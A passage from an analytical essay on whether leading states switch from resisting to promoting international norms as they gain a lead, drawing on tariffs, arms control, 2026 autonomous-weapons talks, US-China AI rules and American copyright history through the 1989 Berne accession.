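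Foreign Policy In Focus' *Kicking Away the Ladder*, a longer version of Chang's argument, gives average tariffs on manufactured goods. Britain charged 45 to 55 percent in 1820, some two generations into its Industrial Revolution, and nothing by 1875. The United States charged 44 percent in 1913 and 48 percent in 1931. By 1950, when American industry had no serious rival and Washington was promoting freer trade, the rate had fallen to 14 percent. President Ulysses Grant had predicted in the nineteenth century that his country would adopt free trade "within 200 years", once it had got everything it could out of protection, but the change took less than half that time.

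A country whose factories can outsell all others gives up little by abolishing tariffs, and it gains customers if other countries do the same. The norm of free trade therefore protected Britain's position in 1860. It began to restrain Britain as foreign industry caught up, and in 1932 Britain brought back tariffs on a large scale. This fits the view well, but many countries raised tariffs during the Depression, so Britain's lost lead can't be the whole explanation.

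Leading countries also tried to keep their technology at home by restricting machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Countries trying to catch up responded with smuggling, poaching and industrial espionage. According to Prospect's *Free trade fallacy*, countries that had caught up this way then became "strong protectors of patents and trademarks".

The economist Irwin (2004) gives the main reply in his review of Chang's book, also titled *Kicking Away the Ladder*. Irwin argues that Chang shows only that tariffs and growth occurred together. The United States also had high literacy, stable government and a huge internal market, and might have grown rich despite its tariffs. Chang also looks only at countries that succeeded. Irwin compares this to a doctor who finds that some long-lived people smoked but never checks whether smoking was more common among those who died young.

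Later evidence mostly favours Irwin on this point. Klein and Meissner (2024), in *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, conclude that high tariffs in the late nineteenth century may have made American manufacturing less productive by weakening foreign competition and drawing in small, inefficient firms.

But this dispute is about whether protection made countries rich. A leader could believe that its old tariffs had worked, and want to deny them to others, even if they had done harm. It is more relevant whether countries change their position on trade when they take the lead, and the record on that is mixed. By Chang's own figures, France collected less in customs duties than Britain, relative to its imports, from 1821 to 1875, though Britain was the industrial leader. The Netherlands, already rich, abolished its patent law in 1869 because it considered patents a kind of monopoly,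 and had no new one until 1912. Governments sometimes act on economic doctrine as well as on whether they lead or lag.

China is another awkward case. An opinion article in Asia Times says it followed Britain and America from protection to free trade, but by the article's own figures, China's average tariff fell from over 50 percent in 1980 to under 10 percent in 2006, when the country was still fairly poor and led in few industries. Irwin's explanation seems better: China opened up because its inward-looking policies had failed. He also points out that world trade rules allow developing countries to protect chosen industries, so they can still use some of the protection that today's rich countries used as they developed.

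### Privateers

Arms control is a better test than trade because it requires states to give up things they could use against each other. One of the earliest cases is privateering, in which governments licensed privately owned ships to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. Britain, France and five other powers abolished the practice in the Declaration of Paris of 1856.

The ban on privateering mostly protected Britain, which had the world's largest navy and a vast merchant fleet that privateers could attack. It restrained the United States, which had a small navy and expected to rely on armed merchant ships in a war. Secretary of State William Marcy replied that his country would sign only if navies also stopped capturing private property at sea, except for contraband. That would have taken away one of Britain's main weapons too, and the proposal was not adopted.

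Five years later the United States reversed its position. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Confederacy invited shipowners to become privateers. It had almost no navy, while the Union had one of the world's largest merchant fleets. Within days, Secretary of State William Seward offered to join the Declaration as it stood, hoping the European powers would treat Confederate privateers as outlaws. Britain wanted to add a statement that American accession would not affect the war already under way. Seward refused, and the talks collapsed.

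In 1898, at war with Spain, the United States announced that it would follow the Declaration's rules and not use privateers, though it never formally joined. By then it had modern steel warships, which destroyed two Spanish squadrons within about ten weeks, so it lost almost nothing by giving up privateers.

The United States resisted the ban when it was a restraint, wanted it when it offered protection, and observed it when it hardly mattered. This supports the view that governments judge a rule by how much it would disadvantage them. It is weaker evidence about leadership, because in 1861 the United States was still far behind Britain at sea. Its position changed because it had a new enemy with a weaker navy than its own. The catching-up explanation also accounts for 1898 quite well, since a strong navy gains from a ban on weapons that weak navies use.

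### China and France join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has different rules for two groups of states. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

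France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, so both qualified from the start to keep their arsenals under the treaty, but neither joined until 1992. China denounced the treaty as a scheme by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their nuclear monopoly. France said it would behave as if it had signed.

For both countries, the treaty was mainly protective. It let them keep what they had and made it harder for their neighbours to get the same. The international inspection system also gives advanced nuclear states extra influence. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that 13 of the 35 seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The treaty did restrict China's freedom to help other countries build weapons, but it didn't limit how many warheads China could own.

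The dates don't fit a simple version of the argument, because if being allowed to keep a bomb were enough, both countries should have joined in 1968. China may have waited because its arsenal was still tiny and its leaders wanted a more secure deterrent before they endorsed a treaty that superpowers had written. By 1992 China had missiles that could reach the United States.

But the Cold War had also ended, and the 1991 Gulf War had led inspectors to a secret Iraqi weapons programme. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. China, which was also trying to repair its reputation after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, announced that August that it would join too. Because its arsenal was secure, China probably gave up little by joining, but the timing depended on politics.

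### Biological and chemical weapons

The clearest case against the view is President Richard Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and had tested them in large field trials. Its programme was probably the most advanced in the world, although Soviet secrecy made comparison difficult. Nixon ordered the stocks destroyed and limited research to defence. No treaty required this, and no rival had offered anything in return. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons for all its members, followed in 1972.

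American officials had two main reasons to think restraint was worthwhile. First, biological weapons had little military value for the United States, because they acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Second, officials worried that biological weapons would spread to poorer countries, because germs are much cheaper than nuclear bombs. The United States might have shown those countries how to acquire a means of mass killing if it had perfected the weapons.

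We can write this choice in the same way as the earlier ones. Let V be the value to a state of the weapon or technology it would give up, and S the security it gains if others give it up or never acquire it. Restraint is worthwhile when

**S > V**

Taking the lead usually raises V, which is why proponents of this view expect leaders to resist. In 1969 V was close to zero even though the United States was ahead, so a small chance of discouraging other countries was enough to justify restraint. Restraint can still fail, because S is large only if others comply, and the Soviet Union secretly continued to develop biological weapons after it joined the convention. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the convention has no formal inspection system, and the world learned of the Soviet programme from defectors. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it feared exposing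 proprietary information. A leader may therefore accept a ban but resist the inspections that would make it credible, since its companies have the most secrets to lose.

A fair test of the view has to classify each norm as restraint or protection before looking at how the leader responded. Otherwise, any restraint that a leader accepts can be counted as protection, and no evidence could count against the view. For example, a defender could argue that the biological weapons ban was protective because it preserved the American lead in more expensive weapons, which is partly true. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is also open to either classification. The United States had carried out about half of all nuclear tests in history, so a ban would have preserved its advantage in test data, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Someone who knew only about the vote might have classified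 the ban as a restraint, even though the test data suggest it was protective.

The history of chemical weapons offers evidence both for and against the view. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. American diplomats signed it, but the army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against it, and the United States didn't ratify it until 1975. This long delay seems to support the view, though by the 1970s the main dispute was over tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. President Gerald Ford settled it by promising to limit their use in war, with some exceptions. Ratification required the United States to give up fairly little, since it could still make and store chemical weapons and it reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

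The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, was much more demanding. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and admit international inspectors. The United States had one of the world's two largest stockpiles, yet it ratified the convention that year and finished destroying its declared stocks in 2023. This is better evidence against the view than the 1975 ratification, because the country gave up a weapon it held in large quantities and accepted foreign inspections. Here too V was low, because American forces could do almost anything they needed with conventional weapons, and S was high after Iraq had used gas in the 1980s.

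Leaders have occasionally limited weapons they valued highly. The START treaties capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's sites to check compliance. Under the first treaty, foreign inspectors watched some missile factories around the clock. In such cases V is large, but S is larger because the rival gives up just as much. Such limits also depend on relations between the two governments. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

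### Autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2026

Lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, are a current test of this view. In November 2026 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for them. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most of the 128 members supported talks on a legally binding agreement, and that the chair had proposed two years for them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the talks, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

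The American government preferred guidelines and had suggested five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia didn't publicly state its position before the meeting, but it had resisted binding rules in the past. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

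The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, describes how the text became weaker in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). In this account, a majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though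 not necessarily a binding one. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by half past three the text contained neither.

The result largely fits the view. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States are top developers of AI weapons and want fewer restrictions. The seven countries that proposed negotiations were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. None of them is a leading military power, so they would give up much less under a ban. Britain, Germany and France took a middle position: they wanted negotiations but proposed to leave open whether the outcome would be binding.

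Russia's conduct suggests that a lead may matter less than a weapon's current usefulness. Russia isn't the leader in AI, yet by Løvold's account it resisted the final wording longer than the United States did. It is also fighting in Ukraine, where both sides rely heavily on drones. For a country in that position, V is high whether or not it leads.

In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals could manage without, whereas today's armies expect autonomous weapons to be important. If armed groups learn to build cheap autonomous drones, fear of further spread could still persuade the leading powers to accept some limits. But they might prefer export controls, which would leave their own weapons alone, to a ban that applied to everyone.

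Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did with landmines. Such a treaty would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but it wouldn't bind either country unless that country joined.

### What to expect as Chinese AI developers catch up

This view predicts that as Chinese developers approach the frontier, Beijing will become more interested in rules against stealing or distilling models and in keeping powerful models away from terrorists. It also predicts that Beijing will become less interested in rules that would slow its own best developers, above all limits on how capable a model may be. The catching-up explanation also predicts the first change, so a better test would be how Beijing responds to a costly restraint, such as a duty to delay a profitable model until it has passed outside tests.

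If this view is right, waiting for China to catch up before seeking an agreement would be a mistake, because China would then have more to lose from restraint. But China might also refuse a rule while it is behind, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, if the rule seemed to make the leader's advantage permanent. An agreement would have a better chance if it restrained American developers at least as much as Chinese ones.

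The weapons cases suggest starting with narrow rules where V is low and S is high. A developer loses few customers if its model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have that help. Open-weight developers would find a rule requiring such refusals harder to follow, because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove them.

Inspection would probably cause trouble even for a rule that everyone accepts. American and Chinese developers both have training methods they want to keep secret, and the more advanced a company is, the more an inspector could reveal. A tester who only sends questions to a finished model learns far less about those methods than one who reads the training code, so governments may agree to tests of finished models sooner than to code inspections.

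## Did the United States protect foreign authors in 1891 because it had caught up?

The American law of 1891 that gave foreign authors copyright is probably the best-known case of a state that changed sides after catching up. The timing fits that view, since by then the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing, and Mark Twain and Henry James had readers in both countries. But the people who fought over the law were mostly American publishers, printers and authors who wanted different things, and few of them thought American literature was ahead.

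### A century of lawful reprinting

Spoo notes in *Without Copyrights* (2013) that Congress kept the 1790 act's permission to reprint foreign books when it revised the law in 1831, and in 1870 extended that permission to foreign plays, music and photographs. The reprinters broke no law, though British authors called them pirates. Twain told a Senate committee in 1886 that if anyone was to blame, it was Congress.

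*Copyright and Social Movements in Late Nineteenth-Century America* (Wilf, 2011) cites an American publisher's estimate that British authors wrote about 70 percent of the books made in the United States in 1820. Readers got these books cheaply. Typesetters, paper-makers and binders also gained, because every firm that reprinted a popular novel had to set its own type.

British authors lost their American royalties, but they could still earn a living from copyright at home, so they kept writing. American authors complained that a publisher had to pay them for a novel but could print a British one without paying its author. They also complained that they earned little from their sales in Britain, where an 1838 law offered copyright to foreign authors only if their own countries did the same for British ones.

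Senator Henry Clay introduced the first bill to protect foreign authors in 1837, after British writers petitioned Congress. Clay was a protectionist, and Wilf argues that he saw foreign copyright as a kind of tariff that would make British books more expensive and help American authors compete. Clay tried three times and failed. In an 1838 report, the Patent Office objected that working families couldn't afford higher book prices, and that in a thinly populated country, cheap editions did the job that public libraries did in Britain.

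From the 1830s, the main opponents of protecting foreign authors were American book publishers, according to *How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation* (Rothchild 2018). They didn't want to negotiate royalties with British authors, and they worried even more about British publishers entering the American market. A London firm that held the American rights to a novel could have printed it in England and shipped it over, and American publishers could not have sold their own editions.

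In the early 1850s, a group of New York publishers drafted a copyright treaty, while publishers in Philadelphia petitioned against one. *Authors, Publishers, and Politicians* (Barnes, 1974) follows the search for an Anglo-American agreement from 1815 to 1854, by which time there was still none. The economic historian Zorina Khan notes that Congress received petitions on the subject more than 100 times up to 1875. Dickens wrote in 1842 that he had no hope of stopping American piracy in his generation, and it was still going on when he died in 1870.

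### The courtesy of the trade

Because foreign books had no American copyright, a New York publisher could pay to typeset and advertise a new English novel, only to see a rival edition from Philadelphia on sale within days. The leading firms dealt with this through an informal rule they called the "courtesy of the trade". *Courtesy Paratexts* (Spoo, 2017) gives the most detailed account of how it worked.

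Once an American publisher had announced a foreign title, the others left it alone. To settle arguments about who had announced first, publishers later expected a firm to back its claim by buying advance proofs from Britain or making an agreement with the author. A firm that had paid an author could also expect first refusal of the author's next book. At least ten major houses followed these rules in the 1870s.

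A firm that broke the courtesy rules usually received a polite letter first. When Harper and Brothers planned to publish Thomas Hardy's *The Return of the Native*, Henry Holt reminded them that his firm was Hardy's American publisher, and they withdrew. If a letter failed, the injured firm might complain in the trade press or cut its prices. In 1854 T.L. McElrath reprinted Dickens's *Hard Times*, which the Harpers considered theirs. The Harpers sold their own edition at half McElrath's price, and his firm reportedly collapsed. Publishers had to punish one another because the courts wouldn't help. A federal court ruled in 1865 that a courtesy claim could "hardly be called property at all".

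Many foreign authors earned something under this system. The Harpers paid Dickens £1,250 for the right to serialise *Great Expectations*, but one publisher estimated in 1876 that a typical payment for advance proofs was between £25 and £100. Scholars still disagree about how many authors were paid and whether they earned as much as they would have under copyright. Foreign authors probably had little bargaining power, since the other leading firms had agreed not to bid.

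The courtesy of the trade was itself a norm, and American firms were following it while British writers still dominated their market. They did so mainly to protect themselves from one another. The courtesy also gave them a reason to oppose a copyright law, because it let them pay authors less than open bidding would. To use invented numbers, suppose a publisher sells 6,000 copies of an English novel and makes 50 cents on each after paying for paper, printing and binding, or $3,000. Typesetting and advertising cost $1,000. Under the courtesy system, the publisher sends the author $500 and keeps $1,500. Under a copyright law, the author can invite bids from several firms and gets $1,000, so the publisher keeps only $1,000.

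Now suppose a cheap reprinter ignores the rule and takes 5,000 of the 6,000 sales. The first publisher makes $500 on the remaining 1,000 copies but has already spent $1,500, so it loses $1,000. A copyright law now looks attractive to that publisher, although the relative quality of British and American novels has not changed.

In the 1870s and 1880s, new firms began to sell foreign novels in flimsy editions, sometimes for as little as ten cents. They had no list of authors to protect and didn't care about their standing with the older houses, so the usual punishments had little effect. Holt paid Hardy a 10 percent royalty until unauthorised editions made his books unprofitable to publish. The cheap reprinters also had a principled defence. George Munro, founder of the popular Seaside Library series, argued in 1884 that courtesy was a monopoly that kept payments to foreign authors low.

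The older firms increasingly wanted legal protection because courtesy no longer protected them. In 1878 the Harper draft treaty proposed copyright for British and American authors in each other's countries, and in 1887 publishers founded their own league to campaign for a law. Charles Scribner's Sons later recalled that it had become almost impossible to profit from reprinting recent English books without protection.

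Wilf dates the first signs of breakdown in the courtesy system to the 1860s, somewhat earlier than Spoo does. By either account, the system broke down before the main publishers' campaign for a law.

### How the printers came round

Authors founded the American Copyright League in 1883. Its supporters called reprinting a national sin and compared it with slavery, less than twenty years after abolition. Putnam, a New York publisher, had already made a similar case in *International Copyright Considered in some of its Relations to Ethics*, arguing that the law should recognise intellectual work as property. The League hired a lobbyist and held public readings by famous authors, two of which raised almost $4,000 in November 1887.

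Moral arguments didn't persuade the printers. Without foreign copyright, American workers set the type for nearly every British book that an American firm reprinted. A law that let British authors license a single edition might have moved that work to London. In 1884 Congressman William Dorsheimer introduced a bill that gave foreigners copyright if their own countries protected Americans. The bill had no requirement about where a book was made, and it failed.

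The compromise came largely from Henry Charles Lea, a Philadelphia publisher who wanted copyright for foreign authors but thought that readers and workers had claims too. He and Senator Jonathan Chace of Rhode Island drafted a bill and invited the authors' league, the publishers' league and the printers' union to suggest changes. The Senate passed the bill in 1888, but it stalled in the Democratic-controlled House. It became law on 3 March 1891, after the Republicans won the House on a promise to protect American manufacturing.

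*A Report on the Effect of the International Copyright Law* (Wright, 1901) sets out the conditions under which a foreigner could get American copyright. The foreigner's own country had to give Americans substantially the same rights as its own citizens. The book had to appear in the United States no later than anywhere else, and it had to be printed from type set in the United States or from plates made from such type. This last condition, the manufacturing clause, was included because the typesetters' unions had asked for it.

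The clause removed the risk that foreign copyright would send printing work abroad. It also reduced what the country gave up, because part of the higher price of a British book now went to American workers. British publishers lobbied against the bill. The leading American publishers also disliked the clause, although it would keep out British editions. They already had a 25 percent tariff on imported books for that purpose, and the clause made them pay to typeset books that British firms had already typeset.

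### Khan's evidence that copying paid

*Does Copyright Piracy Pay?* (Khan, 2004) concludes that the United States benefited from copying foreign works, and that its choice of copyright law depended on its level of economic development. The study covers 1790 to 1920, which allows a comparison between the century of copying before the 1891 law and the years after it. It draws on copyright registrations, information about authors, book titles and prices, a major publishing company's accounts, and copyright lawsuits.

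*Khan (2004)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's catalogue of copyright research, reports that Khan's regressions don't support the old complaint that American books suffered from competition with foreign reprints. Prices may help explain why. Between 1832 and 1858, the Boston firm Ticknor and Fields charged more for uncopyrighted European books than for copyrighted American ones, possibly because readers preferred European authors. If other firms did the same, American novelists weren't always competing with cheaper British ones. But this evidence predates the ten-cent editions, and American authors probably faced stiffer competition once those appeared.

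Khan thinks the gains were largely wider access to books, which helped people learn. This calculation counts only American gains and losses, so it leaves out the royalties that Dickens never received. The gains also depended on Britain continuing to pay its authors, because if every country had copied freely, there might have been fewer good novels to copy.

Khan's summary at Bowdoin College gives much the same explanation for the change of law as the catching-up view. Late in the century, the United States began to produce cultural goods worth protecting, which shifted the balance of gains and losses. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the United States gained from copying. A before-and-after comparison in one country can't easily separate the effect of richer American literature from other changes around 1891, including the collapse of the courtesy system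 and the arrival of typesetting machines.

### How much the law changed

Historians have often treated the 1891 law as the end of American literary piracy. Brander Matthews, a professor who had campaigned for the law, took a similar view thirty years later. In an article discussed in Sunday Magazine's *Thirty Years of International Copyright*, he called it the least adequate law of its kind in any "civilized" nation, but said it had ended the plunder of foreign writers.

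Spoo is more sceptical, because many foreign authors couldn't meet the conditions. A famous novelist could find an American publisher willing to set the type in time to publish on the same day as in London. An unknown poet usually couldn't, because American firms wanted to see how the book sold in Britain first. If it sold well, anyone in America could then reprint it. Thomas Bird Mosher, a publisher in Maine, started in 1891, the year the law passed, and built a business on elegant unauthorised editions of British works.

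Wright's report shows that foreigners registered 8,674 works under the law in 1896 and 8,478 in 1900. Registrations of American works rose from 63,971 to 89,489 over the same period. These totals include music, photographs and other material as well as books. There are no separate figures for foreign works before mid-1895, so the data can't show how quickly foreigners first responded. But they don't suggest that foreign authors took up their new rights in large numbers.

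Of the 70 publishers Wright consulted, 55 broadly favoured the law and 15 opposed it. Houghton, Mifflin and Company said it could now plan its books without worrying about unauthorised reprints. D.C. Heath and Company thought prices had risen by 5 to 10 percent, but said it had paid foreign authors the same royalties before and after 1891. Other firms saw no change in prices. As Spoo points out, the questions compared the law with "piracy" and didn't cover the courtesy system separately, so it is hard to tell what the answers measure.

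Some union leaders were disappointed. They told Wright's investigators that publishers were secretly importing plates from Europe, though they couldn't name a case. They also complained that only one firm now set the type for each British novel, when several might have before.

### A lead, a broken cartel or a moral campaign?

Copyright for foreigners raised the price of competing foreign books, so American authors had a reason to want it while they were behind. Those who supported the law often described themselves as victims, which suggests they didn't support it because they were ahead. An 1887 cartoon showed a ship called "American Literature" breaking up on the rocks of "Foreign Reading Matter". Clay had made the same argument fifty years earlier, when American literature was much weaker.

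Sunday Magazine also reports that foreign works made up about 70 percent of American books before the law, and that the proportions reversed after 1891. If so, American writers came to dominate their own market only after the law changed, perhaps partly because of it. Other countries had acted sooner. Wilf writes that by 1854 only the United States, Russia and the Ottoman Empire hadn't adopted copyright based on reciprocity. That is surely too sweeping, but much of Europe had adopted it by then, including countries that were far from leading world publishing.

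A better argument for the catching-up view is that Americans could earn royalties abroad. Britain had offered reciprocal protection since 1838, and the offer became more valuable as more British readers bought American books. Popular authors such as Twain had more to gain from a deal than American authors had in Clay's time. This may explain why the authors' league was much stronger in the 1880s than earlier groups had been, but it doesn't explain why publishers and printers stopped resisting.

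Wilf gives the moral campaign more credit, saying that success depended largely on groups such as the American Copyright League. The League kept the subject before Congress and made it embarrassing to defend reprinting. But campaigners had been calling reprinting theft since at least the 1840s, and Dorsheimer's bill failed even though the League's membership grew almost tenfold around that time. Congress passed the bill that gave the printers what they wanted.

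The breakdown of the courtesy system probably did the most to make a law possible, because it turned the most powerful opponents into supporters. It wasn't enough by itself, since publishers campaigned for years before the printers agreed to a bill. Foreign pressure seems to have mattered little. Britain offered a bargain but made no serious threat, and its publishers opposed the version that Congress accepted.

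In 1861 the Confederacy passed a copyright law that covered foreign authors, although it had far fewer writers and publishers than the North. It badly wanted British support in the Civil War, and it had hardly any reprinters who could object. In the North, reprinting was a large industry with supporters in Congress, and foreign authors had to wait another thirty years for protection.

Economic growth still contributed to the 1891 law, but less directly than the catching-up view suggests. Millions of new readers made it profitable to sell novels for ten cents, and those novels destroyed the arrangement that had kept the older publishers content without a law. That could have happened even if American novelists had not caught up with British ones.

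## Why the United States joined the Berne Convention only in 1989 and then pressed for TRIPS

The 1891 law gave foreign authors some protection in the United States, but the country stayed outside the Berne Convention for almost another century. American writers, film studios and record companies caught up long before it joined. In 1936 Secretary of State Cordell Hull told President Franklin Roosevelt in a memorandum that the United States was "probably the world's largest producer of literary and artistic works". *Better Late Than Never* (Hatch, 1989), a history of the treaty that Hatch wrote as a senator, quotes the memorandum.

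This delay is a problem for the simple version of the catching-up view. If having something to protect were enough, the United States should have joined Berne by the 1930s. It was not opposed to intellectual property treaties in general. Raustiala notes that it ratified the Paris Convention on patents and trademarks in 1887. But the Paris Convention let each member keep most of its own patent law, while joining Berne would have required Congress to rewrite American copyright law.

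### Three conflicts with American law

Formalities were the oldest conflict between American law and Berne that lasted into the 1980s. American law required a copyright notice on every published copy, and a publisher who left it off could lose the copyright. The horror film *Night of the Living Dead* lost its protection in 1968 because the distributor changed the title and forgot to put the notice back. Owners also had to register again after 28 years if they wanted a second term. Berne's members agreed in 1908 to stop imposing such conditions on one another's authors. But in the United States, schools and libraries relied on the notice to know what they could copy, and some companies liked the rule because it let them use works whose owners had made a mistake.

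The manufacturing clause, which the printers had won in 1891, was also incompatible with Berne, and Congress kept versions of it until 1986.

The third conflict began in 1928, when Berne's members added moral rights to the convention. These let authors claim authorship of their work and object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation, even after they have sold the copyright. American film studios usually own what their employees create and expect to cut it as they like, and magazine editors expect similar freedom with articles. Both feared that a director or writer could use moral rights to block their changes.

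Berne was therefore becoming more demanding while American law stayed much the same. In April 1935 the Senate voted to join anyway, but withdrew its consent three days later because a companion bill to revise copyright law had failed. The House Judiciary Committee's *Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (1988) describes the long absence as a choice by Congress, which hadn't wanted the kind of copyright law that Berne required.

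### Getting the benefits without joining

American companies could get some of Berne's protection without the United States joining. The convention covered a work by an author from a non-member country if the publisher released it in a member country at the same time as at home. Many American publishers did this in Canada, and people in the trade called it the "back door" to Berne.

Simultaneous publication in a Berne country, the "back door" to the convention's protection, worked best for large companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Berne Convention Implementation Act of 1988* (1988) explains that a publisher had to supply enough copies to the public in the second country, and might later have to prove the dates in a foreign court. One American firm's licensee spent a great deal trying to prove simultaneous publication to a Thai court and lost. Most individual authors and composers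 couldn't afford to use the back door. Berne also allowed its members to retaliate against countries that used it. Canada had a rarely enforced law against importing books within 14 days of their publication abroad.

The Universal Copyright Convention of 1952 offered a second route. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, sponsored it largely to bring the United States into a multilateral copyright system, and it was drafted to require as few changes to American law as possible. A publisher who printed the © symbol, the owner's name and the year on each copy satisfied any formalities that other members imposed, so American publishers had to change little. The United States joined in 1955. By 1988 it had copyright relations with almost 100 countries, and joining Berne would add only 24 more.

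These alternatives help explain how a country can lead an industry for decades and still see little reason to join its main treaty. In an invented example, copying abroad would cost American firms $500 million a year if they had no foreign protection. The back door and the Universal Copyright Convention prevent $400 million of that loss, and Berne would prevent another $20 million. If studios and publishers expect moral rights and other changes to cost them $50 million a year, they will oppose joining, however far ahead they are. If their exports then grow fivefold and the cost of the changes stays the same, Berne would save them $100 million a year, and they might change sides.

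The Universal Copyright Convention, which the United States joined in 1955, set much lower standards than Berne, and other countries had designed it around American law. The United States had persuaded them to write a norm that it already followed, which is much easier than accepting one that it didn't. These facts weaken a reasonable defense of the catching-up view, that the United States switched in 1955, or even in 1891, and merely chose a different treaty.

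### What changed in the 1980s

By the 1980s, Congress had, for its own reasons, removed some of the conflicts between US law and the Berne Convention. A 1976 law replaced the two fixed terms of copyright with protection for the author's life plus 50 years, as Berne required.

The manufacturing clause ended partly because of foreign pressure. Congress had set a date for the clause to expire, but in 1982 it extended the clause over President Reagan's veto. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the WTO. A GATT panel ruled against the extension in 1984, and Congress let the clause expire in 1986.

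The United States was also losing influence over copyright rules. When it left UNESCO in 1984, it gave up its vote on the budget and programme that supported the Universal Copyright Convention. At meetings of Berne's members it could only observe. At a 1967 conference in Stockholm, American delegates had watched developing countries win a protocol that would have let them cut protection sharply, though it never took effect because no developed country would ratify it. Revisions to Berne had to be unanimous, so as a member the United States could block such a change alone.

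Losses from copying abroad made copyright protection more urgent. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the United States the world's largest exporter of copyright material, with a surplus of more than $1.5 billion in 1987. It cited an official estimate that weak protection abroad had cost American companies $43 billion to $61 billion in 1986. That estimate also covers patents, trademarks and trade secrets, though Hatch attributes a similar sum to copyright alone. When Reagan signed the Berne legislation, he put the losses much lower, at more than $2 billion for entertainment and more than $4 billion for computers and software. Even these figures may be too high, because many people who buy a cheap copy wouldn't pay full price for the original.

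Joining Berne wouldn't necessarily have reduced these losses. Thailand already belonged to the convention, and American officials considered it one of the worst countries for copying. In Thailand, American copyright holders would no longer have had to prove simultaneous publication, but U.S. membership couldn't have made the police enforce copyright against cassette factories.

A more immediate reason to join was that staying out embarrassed American negotiators. Thai officials pointed out that the United States urged them to meet Berne's standards, and claimed Berne's benefits, without belonging to it. Negotiators from Singapore and South Korea asked why they should adopt strong copyright laws when Washington wouldn't join the main treaty. South Korea then joined the Universal Copyright Convention instead of Berne, and the House Judiciary Committee conceded that it was hard for Americans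 to object. The committee also hoped Berne's standards would become the basis for a new agreement under GATT, and thought American negotiators could argue for them better if the United States belonged to Berne.

The list of supporters suggests that this wider trade agreement mattered a great deal. Pfizer's general counsel testified for Berne in the Senate and reported support from other members of the Intellectual Property Committee, the group of American chief executives that later campaigned for TRIPS. The committee's twelve companies included Merck, Monsanto and General Motors but no film studio, record company or book publisher. A drug company gains little directly from a treaty on books and films, but it would have reason to support one if it expected American membership to help win stronger patents elsewhere.

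### A law that changed as little as possible

In 1985 (according to the Senate committee) or 1986 (according to the House committee), the State Department asked a group of copyright specialists to work out which American laws conflicted with Berne. Congress then took what the House committee called a "minimalist approach", changing the law only where it clearly conflicted with the treaty.

Copyright notices became optional, but the new law encouraged owners to use them by preventing a copyist who had seen a proper notice from pleading innocence to reduce damages. The House bill kept the rule that owners must apply to register a work before they can sue. The final law lifted that requirement for works from other Berne countries but kept it for American ones. Berne allowed this because it restricts only the formalities a country imposes on foreign works.

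Moral rights caused the longest argument. Steven Spielberg and George Lucas asked the Senate for stronger rights for film-makers, while magazine publishers opposed any change. Five members of the House flew to Geneva and Paris in November 1987 to consult foreign experts, who nearly all said that existing American law was good enough. Congress agreed, reasoning that authors could already use laws against defamation, breach of contract and false labelling. It added that nobody could enforce the convention directly in an American court, and that joining would neither expand nor reduce authors' moral rights.

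This approach removed most of the opposition. Both houses passed the final bill unanimously, according to the Copyright Alliance's *U.S. Instrument of Accession to the Berne Convention*, and accession took effect on 1 March 1989. *How and Why the U.S. Finally Joined the Berne International Copyright Convention* (1989) suggests that the small practical effect on American authors may explain why only three major newspapers mentioned the signing, all briefly.

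Berne grew from 77 members in 1988 to 175 by early 2018, with China and Russia among the newcomers. American membership may have encouraged some of them. But the Senate committee said China was already giving "strong signals" of interest in early 1988, so it probably wasn't just following the American example.

When the United States joined Berne in 1989, it had probably been the largest producer of copyrighted works for half a century and had been pressing other countries over copyright for several years. Its lead gave it a reason to care about copying abroad, but it joined when the cost to domestic firms had fallen and staying out had begun to weaken its case in trade talks. This fits the view that states act when refusal harms their interests, except that the United States also wanted to put pressure on others.

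### From counterfeit goods to TRIPS

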